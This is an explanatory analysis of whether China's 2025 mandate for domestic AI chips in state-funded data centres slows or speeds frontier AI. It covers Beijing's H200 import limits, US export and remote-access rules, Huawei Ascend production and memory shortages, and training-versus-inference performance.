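# Does China's domestic AI chip mandate slow or speed frontier AI capability?

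## What does the mandate require, and how has it been applied?

China's domestic AI chip mandate is government guidance from late 2025 that requires new data centres receiving state money to use only Chinese-made AI chips. It is part of a long campaign to replace American technology, and it came three years after the United States began restricting sales of advanced chips to China. The mandate could slow or speed the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at a given time. Chinese chips are weaker than the best from Nvidia, the American market leader, and Chinese factories cannot make enough of them, so forcing data centres to use them should reduce the computing power available. But the guidance also gives Chinese chipmakers guaranteed customers, whose money and engineering effort may lead to better chips later.

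The mandate's effect is hard to isolate because the United States also restricts chip sales to China. A Chinese developer may be short of Nvidia chips because Beijing limits what Chinese organisations may buy, because Washington limits what American companies may sell, or for both reasons.

### AI chips, training and inference

An AI chip performs a very large number of simple calculations in parallel. Developers use it for training and inference. In training, they feed a model enormous amounts of data and repeatedly adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its answers. Training depends mostly on how fast the chip does arithmetic. Inference means running the finished model for users. A chatbot produces its answer a fragment at a time, and the chip has to read parameters from memory again for every fragment, so the processor often sits idle waiting for data. High-bandwidth memory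 (HBM), which manufacturers stack and place right beside the processor, shortens the wait.

Analysts add up different chips in H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the peak arithmetic speed of one Nvidia H100, a chip launched in 2022. A Chinese chip with half that speed counts as half an H100e, regardless of its memory and software. The Nvidia H200, the chip at the centre of the 2026 disputes, has the H100's processor with more and faster high-bandwidth memory (HBM). It still counts as one H100e, though it is clearly better for inference.

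### The guidance of November 2025

Most public knowledge of the mandate comes from Reuters' *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centers, sources say* (5 November 2025), which relied on two unnamed sources. By their account, regulators had in the preceding weeks told new data center projects with any state funding to use only domestic AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove installed foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them. Regulators would decide case by case on projects that were further along.

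It is uncertain how widely the order applies. State funding for AI data centres had passed $100 billion since 2021, by Reuters' count of government tenders, and most Chinese data centres have had some state help with construction. Taken literally, "any state funds" would therefore cover most new building. But the two people did not identify the regulator behind the order or know whether it applied nationwide or only in certain provinces. The Cyberspace Administration of China and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the country's main economic planning agency, did not respond to questions. The article gives one concrete case, a facility in a northwestern province that a private technology company had planned to fill with Nvidia chips. The company had accepted state money, and it put the project on hold before breaking ground.

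Beijing's November 2025 guidance prohibited the H20, then the most advanced chip Nvidia could legally sell to China. It also prohibited the H200 and the newer B200, which the US had already barred from export to China but Chinese buyers could readily find on the grey market.

The mandate also had precedents. Earlier in 2025, Beijing had discouraged large technology companies from buying advanced Nvidia chips, citing security. In 2023 it banned products made by the American memory maker Micron from critical infrastructure, and Micron later decided to leave the Chinese server market.

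Nvidia put its share of the Chinese AI chip market at zero by November 2025, down from 95% in 2022. But *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) cites Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, who puts Nvidia's share at 55% for 2025 as a whole. The two figures can both be right if sales collapsed late in the year. Even so, the sector still ran largely on Nvidia hardware when the mandate reached it.

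### Import limits and the H200

The mandate alone would not stop a private company from putting Nvidia chips in a data centre that it paid for itself. But Beijing separately approves or blocks individual shipments of foreign AI chips, regardless of who is paying for the data centre. These import limits have probably mattered more than the mandate to the large private developers, and the H200 is the best-documented example.

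Washington moved first. After a summit with Xi Jinping, President Trump cleared H200 sales to China in December 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that administers US export controls, put the change into effect on 15 January 2026. Until then it had presumed that it would refuse such licences. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials review applications one by one if the chip falls below two ceilings:

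- a "total processing performance" (TPP) of 21,000, a measure of arithmetic speed that also takes account of the precision of the calculations;
- a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes per second.

The H200 falls within both limits. Exporters must also show that the exports will not make American customers wait longer, send samples to an independent US laboratory, and ship no more than half the volume to China that they ship to US customers. Washington added a 25% tariff on the chips as they pass through the United States on their way to China.

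By May 2026, Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers for Nvidia's H200 chips, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to Reuters. But in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the quantity shipped so far was "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*).

The technology publication The Information reported in the same month that Chinese officials had told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total. Officials wanted the companies to use Chinese processors first for inference, which means running models for users. This policy is more selective than a ban. It reserves scarce foreign chips for training, where Chinese chips have the most trouble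 replacing them, and steers the growing inference business to domestic chipmakers.

In August Beijing approved its first H200 deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent, deciding on import licences case by case (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Each company had to keep most of its US-licensed allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 units, outside the mainland.

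By early November several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 H200s each. About 600,000 more (roughly 600,000 H100e) sat in Hong Kong despite strong demand on the mainland, according to two people quoted in a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). One person in the story said an eight-chip H200 server sold for more than 6 million yuan on the mainland's unofficial market, about three times the price a year earlier.

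The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The company sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, and Kessler had called earlier shipments trivial. At the unofficial price of late 2025, roughly $35,000 a chip including its share of the server, those sales amount to about 70,000 chips. That fits the deliveries of 10,000 each but leaves most of the Hong Kong stockpile unexplained. Nvidia may not yet have booked those chips as sales, intermediaries may have gathered them through other channels, or the two people may have overstated the number. Even so, the evidence is clear enough that for much of 2026 Washington was willing to license more H200s than Beijing would let in.

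### The $295 billion plan

In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that the NDRC was leading work on a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years on a national network of AI data centres, according to *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026). The network would link China's scattered facilities into a single grid by 2028, and two state telecoms companies, China Mobile and China Telecom, would operate most of it. Local suppliers would have to provide at least 80% of the core technology, including AI chips. This appears looser than the mandate, which allows no foreign AI chips, but the two are not directly comparable because the 80% quota applies to all core technology and the mandate's ban applies to only one component.

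Beijing has adopted the computing network, but it is much less clear whether it has adopted the 80% quota. When the Bloomberg story appeared, The Business Times' *China prepares two trillion yuan plan to fund nationwide AI build-out* (2026) described the agencies as still drafting the plan. Leaders had already formalised the network in April as one of six national infrastructure networks, alongside water and power, according to Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026). In October the party's central commission for cybersecurity and informatisation endorsed it again in its plan for 2026–2030. 第一财经's summary of that plan, *国家信息化“十五五”规划* (2026), gives no figure for domestic technology.

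The NDRC's public remarks suggest that the project will not be purely state-run. Nine days after the Bloomberg story, its spokesman Li Chao told a press conference that market forces would play the decisive role in building the network, with the government coordinating and guiding, according to 中国网's *国家发改委谈全国一体化算力网建设* (2026). At the end of July, another NDRC spokesperson, Jiang Yi, expected 4 trillion yuan of new direct investment in computing networks by 2030, twice the sum in the draft. Jiang expected the money to come mainly from enterprises, according to Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026).

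None of these reports gives a domestic share, so the 80% figure is best treated as a draft. If private companies do pay for much of the network, the mandate's state-funding test may not cover their data centres, and Beijing would need a quota or its import limits to keep foreign chips out.

### Washington's rule of November 2026

While Beijing limited chip imports, Chinese developers trained many of their models on Nvidia chips in other countries, mostly in Southeast Asia. Wang of Hutong Research, cited by Kok and colleagues, estimates that Chinese firms get about 30% of their AI computing power from data centres abroad. Neither the mandate nor the import limits apply to this supply, because the chips never enter China.

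Washington moved to restrict Chinese firms' access to advanced chips outside China in two steps. On 31 May 2026, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) reminded exporters that they need a licence to sell advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, including their subsidiaries elsewhere. Chinese firms could still rent chips that others owned. On 16 November BIS filed a rule against such rentals, which took effect three days later. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to prevent companies from using remote access to get around the existing limits on physical shipments.

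*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains how the rule works. Exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know that the data centre receiving them will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. "Significant" means more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance) across linked sites. That is about 760 H100s, at roughly 15,800 TPP each, which is a small cluster for frontier training. Data centres that already serve Chinese clients above that level have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for US-headquartered users.

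The rule also gives Chinese designers fewer ways to have advanced chips made at foreign factories. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips, has since suspended some advanced orders from Chinese designers and steered them towards much older production processes. Washington has therefore restricted both rented Nvidia chips and one source of their domestic replacements.

Nvidia stopped shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the same week. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors about the halt on 17 November and said the company had left those chips out of its sales forecast. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) noted that Kress gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Beijing's refusals or the political mood in Washington could explain it.

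Chinese companies have begun to change their 2027 budgets, but the original report links the changes to a US rule rather than to China's mandate. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027, and may now give domestic suppliers up to half of its budget for buying and renting those chips (Reuters, 2 December, published by AsiaOne as *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*, 2026). Alibaba and ByteDance are making similar shifts. All three are waiting to see how strictly Washington enforces the rule before they settle on an amount.

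Beijing has wanted this substitution all along, but the people who described it to Reuters doubted that domestic factories could meet the demand. A Maybank analyst told Kok and colleagues that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, is already running at 98% of capacity. Tencent expects to spend less in total next year, and its president, Martin Lau, said the US rule "sets everyone back in China."

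### Two comparison cases

How much the mandate sets back Chinese data centres depends on what they would have bought without it. If Washington would let Nvidia sell them H200s, every domestic chip they install under the mandate displaces a better one, and the loss in performance is a result of Beijing's choice. If Washington would block the sale anyway, the data centres end up with domestic chips whatever Beijing decides, and they lose little from the mandate beyond some grey-market supply. The same reasoning applies to the import limits.

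China has been in both situations within thirteen months. Of the chips that regulators' 2025 guidance kept out of state-funded projects, the H20 was the best that Nvidia could then legally sell to China. From January 2026 the H200 was available under licence, so Beijing's refusals meant giving up a better chip. Nvidia has shipped no H200s to China since mid-November, and Washington caused China's loss of rented computing power abroad.

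The mandate's effect still differs by chip. The H200s in Hong Kong are waiting for Beijing's approval. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have also ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that complies with the export controls, at a combined list price above $35 billion. If Beijing blocks those orders, the lost computing power will be a result of its own policy. The US still bans sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, so the mandate changes very little for them.

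## How much computing power does the mandate cost China, now and by 2030?

The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong are the most visible loss of computing power from Beijing's policy, although the import limits, not the mandate itself, keep them there. The size of that loss relative to China's total depends on how much computing power the country already has and how much its factories add each year.

### China's computing power today

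ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, published one of the most detailed public counts, *How Much Compute Does China Have?* It puts China's total computing power at about 2.8 million H100 equivalents (H100e), with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The count includes chips that Chinese firms rent abroad but excludes H200 orders, which were still awaiting a decision.

| Source of computing power | Estimate (H100e) | 90% range |
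|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled foreign chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |

The figures for legal purchases and Chinese-made chips are the most reliable, because they rest largely on sales data and company reports. The figures for rented chips, and for smuggling in 2025, come from simulations that pick a random value for each unknown from a plausible range. The 2025 smuggling estimate rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e because of news that executives at the server maker Supermicro had allegedly plotted to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China.

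ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis* also reaches 2.8 million H100e, based on the computing power that Chinese companies need to train and serve their models. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the demand-side method gives only a minimum of 558,000 H100e, and the 2.8 million figure assumes that Chinese firms use 20% of their total capacity. At 30%, the estimate would be about 1.9 million.

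Other estimates support a total of that size for chips inside China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of estimates by a research group that tracks AI's growth, finds that about 10% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in China, including Chinese-made chips, compared with 72% in the United States. ChinaTalk's total is about 14% of world computing power, but without rented chips it is 1.8 million H100e, or 9%. Epoch also estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100e by the end of 2025 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million), roughly a third of China's total, which implies a total of about 2 million. These estimates are not independent, since ChinaTalk took many of its sales figures from Epoch, but about 2 million H100e inside China at the start of 2026 looks reasonable.

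Total computing power matters even if the best Chinese models come close to American ones, because a country also needs chips to run its models for millions of users. Lennart Heim made an early case for looking at the total in a May 2025 commentary for RAND, an American research organisation. He argued that a "compute advantage compounds into a broader economic advantage over time" (quoted in Hanso 2025, *More than Meets the AI*). Heim wrote before the mandate and before Washington approved the H200, so his commentary is useful for background but not for current quantities.

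### What Chinese factories add

Huawei makes roughly 80% of China's domestically produced AI computing power. In *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that the company will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. Those 1.5 million chips will have the combined computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s. Nvidia will produce about 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s, so Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. Even at the favourable end of Epoch's uncertainty range, the figure is only 6%.

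The gap is also large at individual sites. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, runs on Ascend 910B and 910C chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates its capacity at 81,000 H100e from company disclosures and satellite images of its cooling equipment. That is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. This implies that Colossus 2 has more than a million H100e, more than all the Chinese-made chips in ChinaTalk's count. Epoch expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100e in early 2028, about an eighth of what Colossus 2 has now.

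### The chips in Hong Kong

AsiaOne reported a stockpile in Hong Kong of about 600,000 H100 equivalents. That is 68% of Huawei's 2026 output, 21% of ChinaTalk's total for China, and seven times Horinger's capacity.

At its expected 2026 production rate, Huawei would need almost four years to replace the stockpiled chips. Its best chip, the Ascend 950DT, has about half the arithmetic speed of an H100, so matching the stockpile would take 1.2 million 950DTs. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 320,000 in 2026.

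The comparison changes for inference, because H100-equivalents don't measure memory. They understate the H200's value, and the 950DT's even more, because the 950DT's memory is about as fast as an H100's. By memory speed alone, Huawei would need somewhat more than 600,000 of these chips to replace the stockpile, rather than 1.2 million. It will still make only about half the number needed this year.

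The size of the stockpile is uncertain, but Washington's approvals provide another estimate of how many chips Beijing turned away. Washington reportedly allowed ByteDance and Tencent to buy up to 100,000 H200s each. If all ten approved buyers had the same allowance, Chinese firms could have bought up to a million.

McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who wants Washington to keep its export controls, wrote *China's AI Chip Deficit* after the H200 decision of December 2025. The analysis assumes much larger sales, of 3 million Nvidia H200s to China in 2026, and concludes that this would exceed anything China could make for itself in a year until 2028 or 2029. Washington's approvals appear to have fallen well short of 3 million, so the figure overstates what Beijing gave up.

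All of these numbers measure the effect of the import limits. The mandate alone probably reduces China's computing power much less, because it affects who gets which chips more than how many chips China has. Chinese customers already want more advanced Ascends than Huawei can make. If a state-funded data centre has to switch from Nvidia to Huawei, it mostly takes Ascends that a private company would have bought, and that company then looks for Nvidia chips. The national total falls only if fewer foreign chips enter China, and for private buyers that depends on the import limits. The mandate could still waste some capacity, for instance if state-funded sites leave chips idle that ByteDance or DeepSeek would have used.

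### The loss of rented chips

Washington's November rule on overseas data centres could deprive China of more computing power than Beijing's refusal of the H200s. Before the rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, projected that the overseas computing power available to Chinese firms would grow from about 1 million H100e at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million at the end of 2027, according to Kok and colleagues. If the rule stops all of that growth, China will miss out on 1.8 million H100e in 2027, three times the Hong Kong stockpile.

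That projection is uncertain, because there are only poor estimates of how much computing power Chinese firms rent. King calculated in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (May 2026) that renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity could already be raising China's AI computing power by more than 60%. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese firms can use distant chips for large training runs, because of communication delays. That seems too pessimistic, since Chinese developers have already trained many models in Southeast Asia.

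The rule has already disrupted some projects. Bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance, and at least two of Nvidia's server partners suspended deliveries to customers in Southeast Asia. American policy caused these losses, but they make Beijing's import limits do more harm to Chinese companies, because a company that can no longer rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia has more use for an H200 in China.

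### Memory and manufacturing limits

Huawei's biggest near-term shortage is of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), whose stacked layers are hard to connect reliably. Chinese firms bought more than 10 million stacks from abroad before US controls on HBM took effect around the end of 2024, and Huawei has been using up its share since.

Huawei's 2026 production depends heavily on what memory it can find, as Epoch AI's breakdown shows:

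- 750,000 Ascend 950PRs use a slower type of memory that Chinese factories can make in quantity. These chips suit the first stage of inference, in which a model processes the user's prompt.
- 430,000 older Ascend 910Cs use foreign HBM from the stockpile or from smugglers.
- 240,000 Ascend 950DTs use Chinese HBM.
- 80,000 more 950DTs use smuggled HBM, though Epoch calls its smuggling estimates highly speculative.

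Chips with foreign HBM account for roughly two-fifths of Huawei's output in H100e, because the 910C has more arithmetic power than either version of the 950. Epoch expects the stockpile of foreign HBM to run out in 2026, so Huawei has to replace a large part of this year's production before total output can grow.

Epoch uses projections that CXMT, China's leading memory maker, will raise its HBM capacity from 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2028. Even so, if Huawei relied only on Chinese HBM, it would produce about 1 million H100e in 2028, around 1% of Nvidia's output. This is a low estimate because it leaves out smuggled memory and chips like the 950PR that don't use HBM. Epoch also tested an extreme case in which Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM as it gets from Chinese suppliers, at a cost of more than $40 billion. Huawei's output still reaches only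 11% of Nvidia's in that case.

In Epoch's optimistic scenario, China's HBM capacity grows eighteenfold from the end of 2026, which would let Huawei make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030. That is many times Huawei's present output, but only 12% to 18% of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

As memory becomes easier to get, the processors will hold Huawei back more. US controls prevent SMIC, the chipmaker Huawei depends on, from getting the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon. SMIC can print fine patterns with older machines by repeating steps, but this slows production and raises costs. Its best process in mass production fits about half as many transistors into a given area as the one TSMC will use for Nvidia's next chips. Epoch expects that disadvantage to last through 2030.

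Huawei can partly compensate by putting more silicon in each chip, but larger pieces of silicon are more likely to contain a defect. This is probably why the 950's processor pieces are smaller than the 910C's. Huawei also plans to stack processor layers, a technique it calls LogicFolding, but the first Ascend chip to use it is due in 2030.

The "aggressive" case in McGuire's older forecast had Huawei making 800,000 chips in 2025 and 2 million in 2026. Epoch now thinks Huawei did make 800,000 in 2025, twice McGuire's central estimate. But the aggressive case also put Huawei at about 4% of Nvidia's computing power in 2026 and 2% in 2027, close to Epoch's figures. Huawei's higher output did not let it catch up because Nvidia's output grew so fast.

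### Can guaranteed sales build the industry?

The economic case for the mandate is that China should accept a loss now in exchange for a stronger chip industry later. A factory takes years to build and pay for, and investors are more willing to finance one if they know American competitors will not take its customers. Engineers also learn to reduce defects by producing chips. Customers who have to use Chinese chips will find faults in them and in Huawei's CANN software, and Huawei can then fix those faults.

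There is also a security argument against imports. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, a study of China's debate over the H200, describes a worry that imports would again make Chinese AI depend on a supply that Washington can cut off at will. Nvidia's decision to halt H200 shipments in November gave that worry some support, whatever Nvidia's reason was.

Beijing's behaviour suggests it takes these arguments seriously. In December 2025 McGuire thought China was almost certainly refusing Nvidia's weaker H20 to get Washington to approve better chips. Washington did approve a better chip, but Beijing still kept most shipments of it out. Beijing could have been holding out for Blackwell chips, but a wish to protect Huawei and its suppliers fits the evidence at least as well.

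Chinese chipmakers are gaining market share, but market share is a poor measure of whether protection is working. If Beijing blocks a shipment of H200s, Huawei's share rises even if it doesn't increase production. In *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026), the market research firm TrendForce projected in August that domestic products would take nearly 90% of China's high-end AI chip market this year. It also argued that trade restrictions had sped up the building of a domestic supply chain.

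The main objection to the case for protected demand is that Huawei already has more customers than it can supply. A Maybank analyst told Kok and colleagues that SMIC is running almost at full capacity and that buyers such as DeepSeek face waits of more than a year for the latest chips. Guaranteeing another customer would lengthen those waits without increasing the supply of memory.

DeepSeek's order is the clearest example. The company plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a data centre it is building in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). That is half the 950DTs Epoch expects Huawei to make this year, and equals about 80,000 H100e, roughly what Horinger has now. DeepSeek wanted even more of Huawei's best chips, but Huawei lacked the capacity, according to *DeepSeek планує велике замовлення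 на чіпи штучного інтелекту від Huawei* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian translation of Bloomberg's original report. Filling the order could take more than a year, partly because of the memory shortage. DeepSeek intends to use the chips for inference and has no current plans to train models on them.

Demand in 2026 therefore does little to raise output in 2026. It could matter more for output in 2029 or 2030, because companies are deciding now how many factories to build. Money can help CXMT add memory lines, and Chinese firms can still import many of the machines they need to bond chips together. Money can do much less to help SMIC get around the lithography controls before 2030. US policy also guarantees Chinese chipmakers much of this demand, since Chinese companies cannot legally buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips and now have trouble renting them. The mandate adds most when the US loosens its controls,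 because Chinese chipmakers then know that Nvidia will not take back the whole market.

The 600,000 H200s are equal to 2.6% of Nvidia's 2026 output. Epoch expects Nvidia's annual output to approach 100 million H100e by 2028, so the mandate would have to add roughly 2.6 million H100e to China's output that year to offset the same share. That is more than twice what Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2028 with Chinese HBM. In 2030, 2.6 million H100e would be about 14% to 22% of Huawei's output in the optimistic scenario, but Nvidia will probably have grown further by then, so China would need more. Guaranteed sales could conceivably add that much during such a rapid expansion, but only output beyond what Chinese firms would add anyway because of US controls would count as a gain from Beijing's restrictions.

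More optimistic forecasts for China mostly concern the period after 2030. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) considers a strategy in which factories such as SMIC double their wafer output and Huawei uses advanced packaging to compensate for its older manufacturing process. Doubling the supply of processors would help little while memory is the main shortage, but it could matter by the end of the decade. A commenter in the online discussion *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* gives China "a very serious chance" of overtaking the United States in both computing power and frontier AI after 2030, because China might by then have mastered extreme ultraviolet lithography, which SMIC now lacks, and American data centres might run short of electricity. Epoch also does not expect China to produce extreme ultraviolet lithography machines until after 2030, so the two forecasts are compatible.

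## Can better software and efficient models make up for weaker chips?

Chinese developers will probably be short of computing power for the rest of the decade, so a lot depends on how much they can get out of each chip. Huawei can improve the software that developers use to program its Ascends, and developers can design models that need fewer calculations. Both efforts made progress in 2026. But Ascends still do much worse in training than in inference, and American labs can get most of the same savings in computation by copying the methods.

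### The software feedback loop

Nvidia has been refining its CUDA software since 2007, and Huawei released its equivalent, CANN, more than a decade later. That head start matters because software determines how much of a chip's theoretical speed a developer can use. Epoch AI cites a case on Nvidia hardware in which one inference program produced nearly five times as many tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per chip as another.

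The main software argument for making Chinese labs use Huawei's Ascend chips is that CANN, the software for programming them, will improve only if labs use it. Labs push chips to their limits and run into faults, such as poor memory handling or slow communication between chips. Huawei can then fix CANN and design its next chips around the labs' workloads. Better chips attract more labs, which find more faults. Nvidia built much of its software lead this way, with American labs finding the faults.

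Huawei has tried to start this loop. It has published the source code for many parts of CANN, made Ascends work with common programming tools such as PyTorch, and committed tens of thousands of chips to outside developers. Unlike earlier Ascends, the Ascend 950 also has circuits for programs written in the style CUDA uses.

DeepSeek's experience shows how difficult the early stages of moving to domestic chips can be. The company tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips, but couldn't complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, so it went back to Nvidia. *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* (Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) cites a press report that Chinese authorities had urged DeepSeek to train on Huawei hardware. If the report is right, official pressure to buy domestic chips delayed one of China's best labs in 2025, before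 the mandate existed.

*Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) reported that ByteDance and Tencent also planned to use Huawei's chips for inference and save their Nvidia chips for training. Developers complained of frequent crashes and poor documentation in Huawei's CANN software. A year later, Epoch AI found that Chinese labs still "reach for Nvidia hardware when they can get it."

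It is hard to know how much training happens on Huawei's Ascend chips. Ríos and colleagues searched the public documents of nearly 4,000 popular models and found signs of Nvidia hardware for 1,581 of them. For more than 40%, they found no sign of which hardware was used. Zhipu AI (Z.ai) was the only notable lab that named Ascend in its training documents. Chinese labs have reason to advertise Ascend training because it pleases Beijing, but also reason to hide it because using Huawei's chips can expose them to American sanctions.

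Beijing is rationing chips by reserving H200s for training and steering Ascends towards inference. Huawei therefore learns a lot about running models but much less about training them, which may weaken the feedback loop in training, where Huawei needs it most.

### DeepSeek V4 and LongCat 2.0

DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 model in April 2026 and said it had optimised the model for Ascend chips. Reuters later reported that DeepSeek had used Ascend chips for some of the training. But "training" covers several stages, which have different chip requirements.

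Pre-training is the expensive first stage, in which a model learns from trillions of tokens. Post-training then improves its behaviour and skills. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model generates many candidate answers, other software scores them, and the developer adjusts the parameters to favour the good ones. Most of the time is spent generating answers, which is inference, so Ascend chips can do much of this work.

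According to a leaked transcript, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in July that the company had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei Ascend chips. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) estimates that this many chips could process 3 to 5 trillion tokens a day running the large version of DeepSeek's V4 model, or 11 to 17 trillion running mostly the small one. DeepSeek's paying customers use roughly 3 to 10 trillion a day, so the chips could plausibly handle its paid inference and much of its post-training. There is no good evidence that DeepSeek used them for V4's initial training, and its technical documents don't mention training on Ascend.

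Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, has made a much stronger claim. It says it trained LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on more than 50,000 domestic chips and 35 trillion tokens. LongCat uses only about 48 billion of its parameters for any one token. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to improve it, so:

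6 × (48 × 10⁹ parameters) × (35 × 10¹² tokens) ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations

This rough estimate leaves out some of the model's computation and all communication between chips. By this measure, LongCat was a large training run but not a frontier one. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train. Its more speculative estimate for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, is 5 × 10²⁶, about fifty times LongCat's total.

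Meituan's account is believable. The company said its chips had less memory than Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H800, which rules out the newer Ascends and points to the 910B or something similar. Cunningham calculates that 50,000 such chips would need about 33 days for the training, assuming they do useful calculation at 30% of their theoretical speed, a figure taken from a Huawei run on only about 6,000 chips. Meituan says it never had to roll the training back to an earlier point, but it hasn't disclosed how long the run took, what share of the chips' speed it used, how often chips failed or how much time it lost to recovery. Without those numbers, one can't judge whether Huawei's software has become good or Meituan simply used a lot of chips.

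Meituan's LongCat ranks near Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, well below the best models. It shows that R2's failure was not inevitable and that a Chinese company can finish a big training run without Nvidia chips. Meituan needed a lot of special engineering to do this, including dividing the work across the chips in six ways and moving some of the model's work from calculation to memory.

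### Why the gap is wider in training

Liang told investors that four Huawei chips equal one from Nvidia. This is about right for inference but much too generous for training. Cunningham compares the Ascend 950DT with the GB300, a top Nvidia product from the Blackwell generation:

| Measure | Ascend 950DTs needed to match one GB300 |
|---|---|
| Memory capacity and speed | about 2 |
| Raw arithmetic | about 5 |
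| Inference in practice | 2.9–3.3 |
| Training in practice | 8–10 |

Inference performance falls between the ratios for memory and arithmetic because processing the prompt takes a lot of arithmetic, while generating the answer depends mostly on memory speed. The Ascend 950DT uses about as much energy per token as Nvidia's GB300. At Epoch AI's assumed prices of around $20,000 for the 950DT and $40,000 for the GB300, the two offer the same memory speed per dollar. A Chinese company that mainly serves models to users loses little by switching to Ascends if it can get enough of them.

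Training depends on arithmetic, where Nvidia's GB300 is five times as fast as the Ascend. Every chip must also keep exchanging updates with the others, so a single slow or broken machine can hold up thousands. Delays, failures and weaker software widen the gap to eight to ten times, which means the Ascend loses a further 40% to 50% of its speed relative to Nvidia. Better software could recover that loss, but even perfect software would leave the GB300 about five times as fast.

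### A training run the size of Kimi K3

Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, shows what these ratios mean for a leading model. It has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them for each token. Moonshot hasn't published the amount of training data, so Cunningham assumes 35 trillion tokens, the same as LongCat, and estimates that training took about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. A run of that size would take about 49 days on 50,000 Ascend 950DTs, or 33 to 146 days depending on how well the cluster worked. The same number of GB300s could theoretically finish in about five days.

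Only some of that difference is due to Beijing. Washington bans sales of the GB300 to China, so the H200 is the better baseline for judging the effect of the mandate and the import limits. An H200 has about two-fifths of the GB300's raw arithmetic speed. At equal efficiency, 50,000 H200s would need about 12 days. On these rough numbers, US export controls increase the time from five days to 12, and having to use Ascends instead of H200s increases it to 49.

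A five-week delay would not matter much if the lab did only one run, but developers also test designs and datasets on smaller models before the final run and do post-training after it. The final run may use a fifth or less of the project's computing power. If it uses a fifth, the project would occupy 50,000 Ascends for about eight months, compared with two months for H200s and less than one for GB300s. Researchers also use the results of one experiment to choose the next, so they learn more slowly on slower chips.

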